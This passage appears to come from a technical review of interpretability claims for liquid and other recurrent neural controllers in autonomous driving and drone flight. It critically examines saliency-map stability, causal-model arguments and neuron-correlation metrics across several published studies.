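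The $\mu$ terms are the mean brightness of each image, the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two images are bright in the same places. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The standard procedure computes the score in a small window, slides the window across the image and averages the results. Here $x$ is the saliency map for a clean camera image and $y$ is the map for the same image with noise added. A score of 1 means the noise left the map unchanged.

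A high score shows that the convolutional layers respond in the same places with and without the noise. This matters because a car whose filters respond to raindrops instead of the road is likely to drive badly. But the score does not show that those places influence the steering, since a method that highlighted the middle of every image, whatever the network did, would also score a perfect 1.

A faithful saliency map can get a low SSIM score. Suppose noise creates a bright speck near the verge, and the network steers toward it. A faithful map should highlight the speck, so it would differ from the map for the clean image and lower the SSIM. The low score would correctly indicate a fragile controller, even though the map was accurate.

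The formula also gives higher scores to maps that are mostly black. In a window where the clean and noisy maps are both completely black, all the means and variances are zero, so only the constants remain and the score is exactly 1. If every other window scores 0.5, a controller whose maps are both black in 90% of windows averages 0.95, while one whose maps are both black in half of them averages 0.75. A controller with a narrow focus can therefore look more stable than one with a broad focus even if noise disturbs the lit areas equally.

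### Chemical and electrical synapses

Lechner and colleagues compared a sparse network of LTC neurons with a fully connected network of CT-RNN neurons, so either the neurons or the wiring could have caused the difference. In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. They tested LTC neurons, which have chemical synapses, and CT-RNN neurons, which have electrical synapses, in both NCP and all-to-all wiring. They also tested a fifth network, a CT-RNN with 64 neurons in NCP wiring, which had almost exactly as many parameters as the 19-neuron LTC version.

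All five had a convolutional front end of the same design and learned from recordings of human driving in summer and winter. Farsang and colleagues then drove each network through 125 simulated runs per season in VISTA and counted a crash whenever the car left the road. They repeated the runs with noise that was not part of the training.

| Recurrent network | Parameters | Error on recordings | Crash rate at noise 0.1, summer / winter | Crash rate at noise 0.2, summer / winter |
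|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, NCP wiring, 19 neurons | 1,833 | 0.173 | 0 / 0 | 0.11 / 0.01 |
| LTC, all-to-all, 19 neurons | 6,365 | 0.200 | 0 / 0 | 0.18 / 0.02 |
| CT-RNN, NCP wiring, 19 neurons | 482 | 0.174 | 0 / 0 | 0.20 / 0.08 |
| CT-RNN, NCP wiring, 64 neurons | 1,828 | 0.163 | 0 / 0 | 0.05 / 0.03 |
| CT-RNN, all-to-all, 64 neurons | 8,320 | 0.219 | 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.68 / 0.25 |

The all-to-all CT-RNN was clearly the worst driver and crashed in 2% of winter runs even without noise. The same neurons drove safely when wired as an NCP, so much of the NCP's advantage in the 2020 study may have come from its wiring.

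To assess interpretability, Farsang and colleagues first inspected VisualBackProp maps. The networks responded to the road surface in summer and to its edges in winter. The maps of the NCP-wired networks stayed on the road, while those of the all-to-all networks also highlighted irrelevant parts of the frame. The team then used structural similarity (SSIM) to compare clean and noisy maps, and found that the LTC network with NCP wiring was the most stable.

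The network with the steadiest saliency maps did not crash less often. At the higher noise level, the LTC network in NCP wiring crashed in about 14 of 125 summer runs, and the CT-RNN of equal size crashed in about 6. Over both seasons, the totals were roughly 15 and 10 out of 250. These counts are too small to show that the CT-RNN is the safer driver. The LTC network's SSIM score may also have been raised by the black areas that its narrow focus leaves in its maps.

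Farsang and colleagues applied VisualBackProp only to the convolutional part, which has the same design in all five controllers, so the calculation leaves out the synapses and the wiring. These can affect the map only indirectly, because the convolutional and recurrent parts train together and a different recurrent part may lead to different filters. Such an effect would show how an LTC shapes the network in front of it, but would leave open whether anyone can understand the LTC.

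The paper's other measure of interpretability, the average absolute correlation between each neuron's activity and the car's trajectory, ranks the networks differently. The all-to-all LTC scored 0.66 in summer and 0.70 in winter, about the same as the NCP-wired LTC in summer and slightly better in winter. By this measure it is at least as interpretable as the NCP-wired LTC, although it is less interpretable by its saliency map, which strays off the road.

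### Random weights and altered games

Research on saliency maps in general gives further reasons for caution. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation stayed nearly the same even after several layers had been randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning.

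VisualBackProp computes its saliency map without using the recurrent network. Replacing every weight in the LTC or LSTM with a random number would make the car drive off the road, but the map for any given image would stay identical, with an SSIM of exactly 1. Swapping the trained LTC for an untrained LSTM would not change the map either. The map therefore cannot by itself support a claim that one kind of recurrent network is more interpretable than another.

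Binder and colleagues (2023) defend saliency methods against the randomisation test. They show that random upper layers still tend to pass on the strongest signals from below, so even a good map should change only partly, and that uninformative maps can easily pass the test. Their objection is fair when a method is rejected because its maps change too little, but it does not help much when the maps cannot change at all.

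*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) examined the explanations researchers draw from saliency maps of reinforcement learning agents that play Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a bright patch on the map near a gap in the wall suggests that the agent has learned to aim for the gap. Atrey and colleagues turned such explanations into predictions and tested them by changing the game, for example by mirroring the wall so that the gap appeared on the other side. The results often failed to support the explanations, and the researchers concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them.

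To test the hypothesis that a driving network steers by the curbside, researchers could move a parked car or narrow the road in a simulator, which avoids the seams and black patches that come from editing pixels. If the controller is recurrent, the change has to last, because a network that remembers a lane line may steer normally when the line vanishes for a single frame.

In closed loop, the car's movements affect what the network sees next, so the drives with and without the change soon differ in far more than the parked car. This does not happen in NVIDIA's test, which used separate images. An engineer who wants to know what the network responds to can compare the first steering responses, before the drives diverge. Comparing the whole trajectories includes the effects of the car's own movements, which is closer to what an accident report needs.

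## Causal models of the controller and its environment

Moving a parked car in a simulator can show that a network's steering depends on the car, but not whether a good driver's would. Some researchers set a higher standard, under which a controller is interpretable if its equations represent the causes at work in its task. *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* (Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) argues that liquid time-constant networks (LTCs) meet this standard because of the form of their equation. The claim matters because imitation learning is prone to causal confusion, in which a network copies a driver's actions but bases them on something other than what caused the driver to act.

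### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings, in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network receives images of the windshield and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the network that receives the full images learns to brake only when the light is on. The network with the masked images drives better because it has to detect pedestrians.

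A made-up example shows why the fault is hard to detect in the recordings. Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames a second, the driver brakes once for three seconds, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong in only two of the 600 frames: the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and the first frame after it, when the light is still on. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the fault, because the light follows the pedal there too. In closed loop, the network has to press the pedal itself. The light is off at the start, so the network does not brake and the light never comes on.

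De Haan and colleagues express the difference in the notation of causal inference. Recordings give $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of the expert's action $A$ given the observation $X$. A robust controller needs $p(A \mid do(X))$, where $do(X)$ means setting $X$ from outside, which cuts its links to its usual causes. If a passenger could switch the brake light on and off by hand, the driver would ignore it, so the light has no effect on $p(A \mid do(X))$ even though it strongly affects $p(A \mid X)$. The 2025 paper *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* describes the hazard on the road as the hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

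To produce the fault on purpose, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in several standard control tasks. In Atari games, they printed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, these networks had lower error on held-out data but still scored fewer points.

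Recurrent controllers can have this problem even without a light or a number on the screen, because their hidden state can carry traces of earlier actions. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared two driving networks in the video game GTA V, identical except that only one received the car's past positions. The network with the history did better on held-out recordings, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When driving in the game, however, it covered less distance, 145 units against 269, and averaged more collisions, 6.5 against 3.4.

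However, a gap between the two kinds of test does not prove causal confusion. Göhring, Bouzidi and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate motion predictors did not always improve closed-loop driving, which also depended on how consistent the predictions were over time and how well they suited the planner.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose experiments. They treat the observation as $n$ separate factors, each of which may or may not influence the expert, so there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, or 1,024 for ten factors. They train a single network to act under every set by blanking out randomly chosen factors. They then choose between the sets either by asking the expert about situations where the resulting policies would act differently, or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. The information about causes comes from these interventions, and the method works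 with any architecture.

### Dynamic causal models

Vorbach and colleagues look for causal structure in the architecture itself. They start from dynamic causal models, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2003 and which neuroscientists use to study how brain regions influence one another. The simplest version is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \Big(A + \sum_j u_j B_j\Big)x + C\,u$$

where $x$ lists the activity of each region and $u_j$ is the $j$-th external input. The matrix $A$ holds the influence of each region on the others when there is no input. Each matrix $B_j$ states how input $j$ changes those influences, and $C$ states how strongly the inputs drive the regions directly. The model is called bilinear because it multiplies inputs by states.

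Suppose $A$ contains an influence of 0.5 from a visual region to a motor region. A flash of light could act through $C$ by raising activity in the visual region. An instruction to pay attention could act through $B$ by adding 0.3 to the influence, raising it to 0.8. Vorbach and colleagues call effects through $C$ external interventions and effects through $B$ internal ones.

### The argument that LTCs are causal

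For any system $dx/dt = F(x, I)$ with input $I$, the matrices are derivatives of $F$. $A$ is its derivative with respect to the state, $C$ its derivative with respect to the input, and $B$ the mixed second derivative. Vorbach and colleagues calculate $B$ and $C$ for the LTC. For a single neuron, writing $a$ for the LTC's learned constant to avoid confusion with the matrix $A$, the equation is

$$F = -\Big(\frac{1}{\tau} + f\Big)x + f a, \qquad f = \tanh(w_r x + w I + b)$$

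Differentiating it gives

$$C = w(1 - f^2)\,a \quad \text{at } x = 0, \qquad B = w(f^2 - 1)\,[\,2 w_r f(a - x) + 1\,]$$

Their proof requires that the equation have a unique solution, so that a given starting state and input lead to only one future, and that the coefficients $B$ and $C$ exist. The solution is unique if $f$ is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how steeply it can change, and the calculation above gives $B$ and $C$. They conclude that an LTC is a dynamic causal model, and add that training preserves this property because a unique solution can also be run backward to compute the weight adjustments.

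They deny the same status to the neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), a more general continuous-time network, because they write it as $dx/dt = f(x, t)$. This form has no input term, so the network cannot respond to changes in its surroundings. The limitation comes from how they write the equation, and adding $I$ to the arguments of $f$ would supply the missing coefficients.

The CT-RNN also passes the test once it has an input. Taking the same derivatives of $-x/\tau + \tanh(w_r x + wI + b)$ gives $C = w(1-f^2)$ and $B = -2\,w\,w_r f(1-f^2)$, and its solution is also unique. The proof therefore does not distinguish liquid networks from the older networks they replaced. An LSTM works in discrete steps, but its forget gate multiplies the stored state by a number that depends on the input, the kind of product $B$ describes. *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*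 acknowledges that gates could count as implicit interventions, but says a proof is not feasible because dynamic causal models and LSTMs have no direct relation. The lack of a proof is weak support for its claim that LSTMs "are not causal models".

A more serious objection is that the proof holds for any weights. It applies equally to an LTC that has learned to brake in response to the brake light and to one with random weights. For the LTC that learned the brake-light rule, $C$ would contain a large coefficient for the light, which would correctly describe what drives the network's neurons but not what made the human driver brake. Training does not fix this, because it reduces the error on recordings, where the brake-light rule has hardly any error.

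The comparison with neuroscience also fails because the variables stand for different kinds of things. In a brain study, $x$ refers to known regions, and the experimenter usually decides when each input occurs. In a liquid controller, $x$ refers to hidden neurons and $I$ to features learned by a convolutional network, neither of which is labeled. An engineer could find that feature 12 strengthens the link between two neurons without knowing whether feature 12 responds to a pedestrian.

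### Drones in a simulator

Vorbach and colleagues also tested the claim on simulated drones. Their networks received only camera images, but learned from flights by a path-planning program that had access to the map. The drone flew to a red cube less than 25 metres away in one task, chased a moving target in another, and followed a series of markers in the "hiking" task. They compared an NCP built from LTC neurons with an LSTM, an ODE-RNN (a recurrent network whose state follows a neural ODE between images), a CT-GRU (a continuous-time version of the GRU) and a convolutional network without memory. All had roughly similar numbers of parameters. The table gives the percentage of successful flights out of 50.

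| Network | Static target, clear | Static target, light rain | Static target, heavy rain | Chasing, clear | Chasing, fog | Hiking, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional only | 36 | 32 | 2 | 50 | 42 | 0 |
| LSTM | 24 | 22 | 4 | 66 | 62 | 2 |
| ODE-RNN | 18 | 18 | 2 | 52 | 42 | 4 |
| CT-GRU | 40 | 60 | 32 | 38 | 36 | 0 |
| NCP | 48 | 52 | 60 | 78 | 52 | 30 |

Scores on recordings did not predict these results. In the hiking task, the ODE-RNN scored best on held-out forest recordings, at −0.896, where −1 is perfect, while the NCP scored −0.676. In flight, the ODE-RNN completed 2 of 50 hikes and the NCP completed 15.

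The NCP had the highest success rate in eight of the ten conditions tested. Some of its leads are small, such as 24 successful flights against the CT-GRU's 20 on the static target in clear weather. With 50 flights, a measured rate of 48% is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 62%. The results for hiking and for the static target in heavy rain are much harder to attribute to chance.

Those results are good evidence that the NCP flew better, but they cannot show that its causal form was the reason. None of the other models had the NCP's sparse four-layer wiring, and Vorbach and colleagues did not test a CT-RNN with that wiring. When Farsang and colleagues later made that comparison for lane keeping, the CT-RNN drove about as safely as the LTC. Vorbach and colleagues also cite saliency maps that highlight the target only for the NCP, but they computed these maps with VisualBackProp,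 which leaves out the recurrent network.

### Flying to a red chair

Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) tested networks on real drones in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*. The networks learned from recordings of a human pilot flying toward targets in a wood in summer, autumn and winter. In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair and had to come within 2 metres and keep the chair centred in the camera image for 10 seconds. The team flew each network 40 times in each of four places: the training wood, another part of the wood, a campus lawn surrounded by buildings, and a brick patio where they had placed other chairs, some also red. The table gives the number of successful flights out of 40.

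| Network | Training wood | Other wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 34 | 38 | 36 | 27 |
| NCP with LTC neurons | 40 | 38 | 23 | 21 |
| LSTM | 33 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| ODE-RNN | 25 | 33 | 7 | 10 |
| GRU-ODE | 20 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a second test in the training wood, the drone started farther from the chair, and each network flew it ten times from each distance. The CfC reached the chair in nine flights from 20 metres and two from 30 metres. The LSTM never reached it from either distance.

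Chahine and colleagues write that this level of robustness is "exclusive to liquid networks", although the LSTM did slightly better than the NCP on the lawn, with 25 successes against 23. They link the results to the finding that liquid networks are dynamic causal models. But the most robust network was the CfC, a separate model that the 2021 proof does not cover. The causal explanation also fits poorly with the LTC version's much worse results on the lawn. *Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure* (2023) nevertheless repeats the causal claim as a reason to use liquid networks, although the network it uses is a CfC.

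### From good generalisation to causal structure

How well a controller generalises is some evidence of whether it has learned the right causes. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy that correctly predicts the expert's action under every intervention must have the right causal graph. A controller that relies on an accidental correlation should fail once something breaks that correlation.

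A limited set of tests breaks only some correlations, though. A drone that simply flew toward the largest red patch in view could do well in both woods and on the lawn without recognising a chair, provided nothing else there was red. Of the four places, the patio is the best test of this shortcut because it contained other red chairs. There the LSTM failed in 29 of 40 flights, the NCP in 19 and the CfC in 13. The NCP and CfC did much better than the LSTM, but their failure rates are high for networks said to have captured the causes of the task.

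Good training can also make networks generalise without a special architecture. In *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022) studied what they call the causality gap, the difficulty of moving from open-loop training to closed-loop driving. They trained 21 image-processing networks for lane keeping on summer and winter recordings, tuned the training settings for each network, and varied the brightness and colour of the images. They also generated views in which the car pointed the wrong way, so the networks could learn to recover.

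The team then drove each of the 21 networks 200 times in each of five conditions in the VISTA simulator. None crashed in the 8,400 summer and winter runs. Every network crashed in some runs under the conditions missing from the training data, with crash rates ranging from 0% to 32% in autumn, 12% to 36% in spring, and 16% to 67% at night. The best network overall crashed in 88 of its 1,000 runs and the worst in 239. Lechner and colleagues concluded that training set-up and data diversity mattered more than architecture. They saw a similar pattern when networks imitated a program that played 13 Atari games.

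The 2022 study shows that a network can go from failing in closed loop to driving without crashes for reasons unrelated to causal equations. Researchers comparing architectures therefore have to train every network equally carefully before they can attribute better performance to the equations. The study does not refute the drone papers, because it compared networks that process images without memory, and lane keeping needs less memory than following a hidden target. It also suggests liquid networks as a direction for future work.

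Size is another possible explanation. The same team (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues) later reported in *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels* (2024) that scale was the strongest factor in closed-loop generalisation, whatever the architecture. This fits the 2022 results, where the larger version crashed less often in five of the six families that came in "tiny" and "small" versions. For the compact liquid controllers, being small could instead be an advantage, since a large recurrent network may memorise a small set of flights. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (2024), the LSTM is about 25 times as large as the liquid networks it is compared with, so a difference in performance could come from size as well as from the equations.

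Zong and colleagues suggest that the LTC's adaptive time constants may be the main reason for its reported robustness. A neuron that adjusts how fast it responds could cope better with changing conditions whether or not it had picked up the right cue. But adaptive time constants cannot fully explain the robustness either, because the LSTM's gates do something similar. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the neuron, the wiring, the size and the training one at a time, and test each version with misleading cues like the extra red chairs.

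### Changing the inputs of a driving model

Changing the causes is a more direct way to find out which ones a controller responds to. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study from Baidu, did this with DriveInsight, a much larger system than the lane-keeping networks. DriveInsight combines data from four cameras and a laser scanner into a bird's-eye view of the surroundings. A planner uses this view together with separate inputs for speed, the map, obstacles, traffic lights, stop signs and the route. The team masked some inputs at random during training to discourage shortcuts, so a missing input was probably closer to what this network saw in training than a black patch is to what an ordinary image network sees.

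The researchers set one planner input at a time to zero and measured closed-loop driving in the CARLA simulator. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each collision or traffic violation. Removing the bird's-eye view made the score much worse. Removing the map, the high-level command (such as "left" or "straight"), the stop signs or the obstacles made no significant difference. Li and colleagues conclude that these four inputs are unimportant to the final plan.

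The result for obstacles is probably due to redundancy, as when someone masks only one of two lane lines. The bird's-eye view likely contains the obstacles too, so the planner can do without the separate list. Removing an obstacle from both inputs at once would test this. The result for stop signs may instead arise because a score averaged over whole routes can hide the effect of an input that matters at only a few junctions. Comparing the planned path with and without the sign at those junctions would be a more sensitive test.

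Newer methods use similar changes during training to prevent causal confusion. *GABRIL* (2025) describes an earlier method, OREO, that groups pixels into objects and randomly masks whole objects so that a network cannot depend on any one of them. GABRIL uses records of where people looked to steer the network's attention toward what mattered to them, and combining it with OREO works better than OREO alone. Gaze is only a rough guide to causes, since a driver may glance at the brake light without acting on it.

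Baidu's experiments establish what the planner depends on, but a causal account of the task also requires knowing what the expert depends on. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that covering the brake light greatly improves the imitator, which is easy to do once someone knows that the light is a nuisance. DriveInsight would be convenient for finding less obvious cases because its expert is a rule-based program. Researchers could switch a traffic light or delete a pedestrian, run the expert and the network from the same moment, and count how often the change affects only one of them. They could use the same test to score an LTC and an LSTM on how well the causes of their decisions match the expert's.

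## Reading the controller's hidden-state activity

Under another definition, a controller is interpretable if someone can relate its internal activity over time to what the machine is doing. For example, an engineer might plot each neuron's activity during a drive and notice that neuron 7's activity rises in every left bend. This gives information about what happens inside the network between the image and the steering angle, whereas switching a traffic light in a simulator shows only whether the controller responds to it. Comparing two architectures requires a metric, and researchers have proposed several that measure quite different properties of the same activity curves.

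### A worm's reflex that parks a robot

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, built a controller from a neural circuit that makes the roundworm *C. elegans* move forward or backward when something taps its dish. The circuit has 11 neurons and 28 synapses. They kept the worm's wiring and tuned the parameters by random search, repeatedly making small changes and keeping those that improved the controller's performance.

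One task was to park a wheeled robot. The circuit's sensory neurons received a start signal, the robot's position and its heading. In a simulator, the circuit learned to drive forward, turn left, drive forward, turn right, drive forward and stop. The team then moved it to a real robot. When they plotted each neuron's activity along the route, the command neuron AVA was highly active during the right turn, and another command neuron, AVB, was active during the left turn.

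In Definition 1, Hasani and colleagues turn such observations into a measure by classifying how a neuron contributes to a motor neuron, such as RGT, which turns the robot right.

1. Record the activity of both neurons at every time step of a run.
2. Plot each time step as a point, with one neuron's activity on each axis.
3. Take the slope between each pair of consecutive points and convert it to an angle between −90 and 90 degrees.
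4. Make a histogram of the angles and count how many are positive ($P$) and how many are negative ($N$).

The angle is positive when both neurons rise or both fall. If AVA rises by 2 millivolts while RGT rises by 1, the slope is 0.5 and the angle is about 27 degrees. If RGT falls by 2 instead, the angle is −45 degrees.

As printed, the rule is that the contribution is positive if $P$ is more than half of $N$, negative if $N$ is more than half of $P$, and "in phases" otherwise, meaning that the neuron sometimes moves with the motor neuron and sometimes against it. This rule does not work because the first two conditions overlap. With 60 positive and 40 negative angles, each count is more than half of the other, so the contribution is both positive and negative. The "in phases" case occurs only when both counts are zero. The intended rule was probably that one count must be more than twice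 the other, which would put the 60–40 neuron in the third category.

For the right-turn motor neuron, Hasani and colleagues list AVM, AVD and AVA as positive contributors, PVD, PLM and PVC as negative ones, and DVA and AVB as changing with the phase of the manoeuvre. They cannot have obtained the negative and phase-dependent labels from the printed rule.

Even with the rule repaired, the labels depend only on whether two neurons move in the same direction, so a small change on a straight stretch counts as much as a large one in a turn. Delays also distort the labels. If a motor neuron follows another neuron perfectly but a quarter of a cycle late, the two move in the same direction only half the time and are labelled "in phases". A sensory neuron that encodes distance travelled rises throughout the run, so its label depends only on whether the motor neuron spends more time steps rising or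 falling. "Contribution" is therefore too strong a word. To establish a contribution, the team would have had to hold AVA at a fixed value and see whether the robot still turned right.

The study also compared the worm circuit's performance with that of an LSTM and a feedforward network with the same number of cells, but it gives contribution labels only for the worm circuit. It therefore helps interpret that one controller but doesn't show which architecture is most interpretable.

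### Testing LSTM cells one at a time

Hidden-state activity depends on the route on which it is recorded. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) avoided this dependence by giving every cell the same test signals. They ran each LSTM cell on its own, using that cell's weights, and fed it either a step that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through or a sine wave.

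The two main numbers from the step response are the delta response, which is the difference between the cell's starting and final outputs, and the settling time, which is how long the output takes to come close to its final value. The sine wave yields the size and frequency of the cell's oscillation. Another metric subtracts the means from the input and output, then multiplies the two together to determine whether they rise and fall at the same time.

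The main example is an LSTM with 64 cells that recognised handwritten digits from a sequence of 784 pixels. Settling times separated about 20 fast cells from about 10 slow ones. When the researchers showed the whole network a 6 and sorted the cells by settling time, the fast cells reacted almost at once and the slow cells somewhat later, as the isolated tests had predicted. The researchers also removed cells and measured the loss of accuracy, and they report that some of the metrics identified cells that mattered on all four datasets. This evidence is stronger than the parking study's because it includes interventions.

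An engineer could run the same tests on an LSTM and an LTC and compare the distributions of settling times. However, a cell may behave differently in isolation than in the network, because removing the other cells also removes every loop that passes through them, and a recurrent network can store information in such loops. The test signals are also artificial, since features of the camera image don't follow sine waves on real roads.

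### Small controllers for flight

Tylkin, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied neuron-level reading to flight in *Interpretable Autonomous Flight Via Compact Visualizable Neural Circuit Policies*. Their NCPs learned to reach goals and avoid moving obstacles. One of them, using 200 KB of memory, flew a small commercial drone from a Raspberry Pi Zero, a very cheap computer. Like the designers of the 19-neuron driving network, Tylkin and colleagues argue that the policy is interpretable because it has so few neurons.

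Some curves may not make sense even when a researcher can inspect all of them. For example, a network of 19 neurons could spread every decision over all 19. A researcher still needs a score to claim that one small network is easier to read than another of the same size.

### Nine architectures on one road

Farsang and Grosu make the most direct comparison. They trained each of their nine 19-neuron lane-keeping networks three times and recorded the neurons' activity while the networks drove one kilometre in VISTA, in summer and in winter.

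Besides the LSTM, GRU, CT-RNN and LTC, they tested the minimal gated unit (MGU), which merges the GRU's two gates into one. The other four networks have liquid capacitance. Two are LC networks, which have electrical synapses, and two are LRC networks, which have chemical synapses. Each type has a neural activation (NA) form, in which all of a neuron's outgoing connections share one learned activation curve, and a synaptic activation (SA) form, in which each connection learns its own.

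For each neuron, Farsang and Grosu correlated its activity $h_i$ over the drive with the network's steering output $\hat{y}$. They took the absolute value, so that a neuron that falls in left bends counts as much as one that rises, and averaged over the neurons:

$$S = \frac{1}{19}\sum_{i=1}^{19}\left|\,\text{corr}(h_i, \hat{y})\,\right|$$

The table gives this score for both seasons, along with the error on held-out recordings.

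| Network | Correlation, summer | Correlation, winter | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.450 ± 0.282 | 0.434 ± 0.285 | 0.145 |
| GRU | 0.395 ± 0.269 | 0.368 ± 0.274 | 0.146 |
| MGU | 0.383 ± 0.253 | 0.411 ± 0.269 | 0.145 |
| CT-RNN | 0.390 ± 0.267 | 0.315 ± 0.243 | 0.218 |
| LTC | 0.666 ± 0.296 | 0.662 ± 0.274 | 0.181 |
| LC-NA | 0.477 ± 0.243 | 0.428 ± 0.254 | 0.173 |
| LC-SA | 0.462 ± 0.273 | 0.533 ± 0.246 | 0.163 |
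| LRC-NA | 0.652 ± 0.293 | 0.693 ± 0.292 | 0.139 |
| LRC-SA | 0.645 ± 0.321 | 0.766 ± 0.243 | 0.142 |

Farsang and Grosu state that the two LRC networks correlate more than 1.5 times better than the other models, but their numbers support this in both seasons only for the GRU, the MGU and the CT-RNN. The LTC scored slightly higher than both LRCs in summer, and the LRCs beat it by factors of only 1.05 and 1.16 in winter. The claim also fails for the LC-SA in both seasons, and for the LSTM and LC-NA in summer.

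Judging by these scores, chemical synapses also seem to matter more than liquid capacitance, although Farsang and Grosu call both essential. Replacing the CT-RNN's electrical synapses with chemical ones, which gives the LTC, raises the score by 0.28 in summer and 0.35 in winter. Adding liquid capacitance to the CT-RNN, which gives the LC-NA, raises it by only 0.09 and 0.11. Adding liquid capacitance to the LTC, which gives the LRC-SA, lowers the score by 0.02 in summer and raises it by 0.10 in winter.

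The standard deviations are very wide, and Farsang and Grosu do not explain what they cover. They probably show the spread among neurons, since the average of 19 neurons is unlikely to vary this much between training runs. If so, a network with a mean of 0.65 may have some neurons near 0.95 and others near 0.35, and the lower-scoring neurons remain largely unexplained. If the standard deviations instead show the spread among the three runs, the summer gap of about 0.2 between the LRCs and the LSTM could easily be due to chance.

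The large gap between chemical-synapse networks and the rest is more credible than the small differences among them, partly because the all-to-all LTC had almost the same scores in an earlier study by Farsang and colleagues (2024). But they also found that NCP wiring raised the CT-RNN's correlation by about 1.5 to 2 times over all-to-all wiring, which brought it very close to the LTC's. The CT-RNN's low score in the table may therefore apply only to dense wiring.

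### What the correlation can miss

The score measures how closely the neurons' activity correlates with the steering output, but the network computes that output from the same neurons, so some correlation is built in. A network whose neurons all copied the output would score a perfect 1.

A neuron can also be easy to understand but still score zero. Suppose a car passes a left bend, a straight, a right bend and another straight, with steering outputs of 1, 0, −1 and 0. A neuron that is active in bends regardless of direction has activities of 1, 0, 1 and 0. Its correlation with the steering is zero because the left and right bends cancel out. An engineer would find this neuron useful, but it would lower the network's interpretability score.

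Smoothness may also affect the comparison. Farsang and Grosu plot two of the 19 neurons for each network and observe that activity changes smoothly along the road in the LTC and LRC networks but is more scattered in the others. They attribute this to liquid resistance. Steering on a real road also changes smoothly, so a network that filters out rapid fluctuations will tend to correlate better with it, as well as produce curves that are easier to read. Filtering the LSTM's recorded activity before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap comes from smoothness alone.

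Synaptic activation made the hidden-state activity easier to relate to the steering in winter, raising the score from 0.693 to 0.766 for the LRC, but it made almost no difference in summer. It also made the mechanism harder to work through. Nineteen fully connected neurons have 361 recurrent connections, so a person tracing the calculation would have to examine up to 361 activation curves instead of 19. Farsang and Grosu show that one neuron in the LRC-SA did learn different curves for different connections.

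Their other measure of interpretability, the structural similarity (SSIM) of saliency maps under noise, leaves out the recurrent network. They compared 1,600 pairs of images for each condition. The LRC maps were the most stable, and the LC maps were about as stable as those of the gated networks. The LRC-SA did best in summer and about as well as the LRC-NA in winter.

In these results, models with low validation loss did not always have neurons that correlated strongly with the steering. The LRCs did well on both measures. The LSTM's loss was almost as low as theirs, but its neurons correlated much less with the steering. The LTC had one of the highest correlations but the second-highest loss. An engineer choosing between the LSTM and the LTC would have to decide whether loss or correlation mattered more.

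None of these scores shows that a highly correlated neuron affects the car. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, a 2026 paper on networks that have to stop at a particular location, uses a design that could separate correlation from influence. It ranks the 16 neurons whose activity correlates most with location by a second measure, the displacement score, and compares the effect of zeroing the top eight with that of zeroing the bottom eight. For lane keeping, an experimenter could zero neurons with equal correlations and measure how far the car drifts.

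Activity can also predict upcoming behaviour. *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021) tests this with a simulated robot in a maze. The researchers recorded activity in the robot's recurrent network on the straight corridor before a junction, built an average pattern for each route from 15 trials, and used five other trials to test whether the patterns predicted which way the robot would go. They did the same on the return corridors to test whether activity indicated where the robot had been. Current movement on a straight corridor is a poor guide to the robot's route, so successful prediction would suggest a plan or memory that correlating activity with the current steering angle could miss.

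### Fixed points

When information is spread over several neurons, researchers need to analyze the hidden state as a whole. In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed looking for fixed points, which are states where a recurrent network would stay if its input did not change. Their method describes the network as $dx/dt = F(x, I)$, with state $x$ and input $I$, and has four steps.

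1. Hold the input at a chosen value, such as the camera features for a straight road.
2. Start from states the network visited while running, and search for states where $q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}|F(x, I)|^2$ is zero or very small. This quantity measures how fast the state is changing, so a small value marks a state that changes slowly.
3. At each such state, compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $F$ with respect to $x$. It approximates the network by a linear system nearby.
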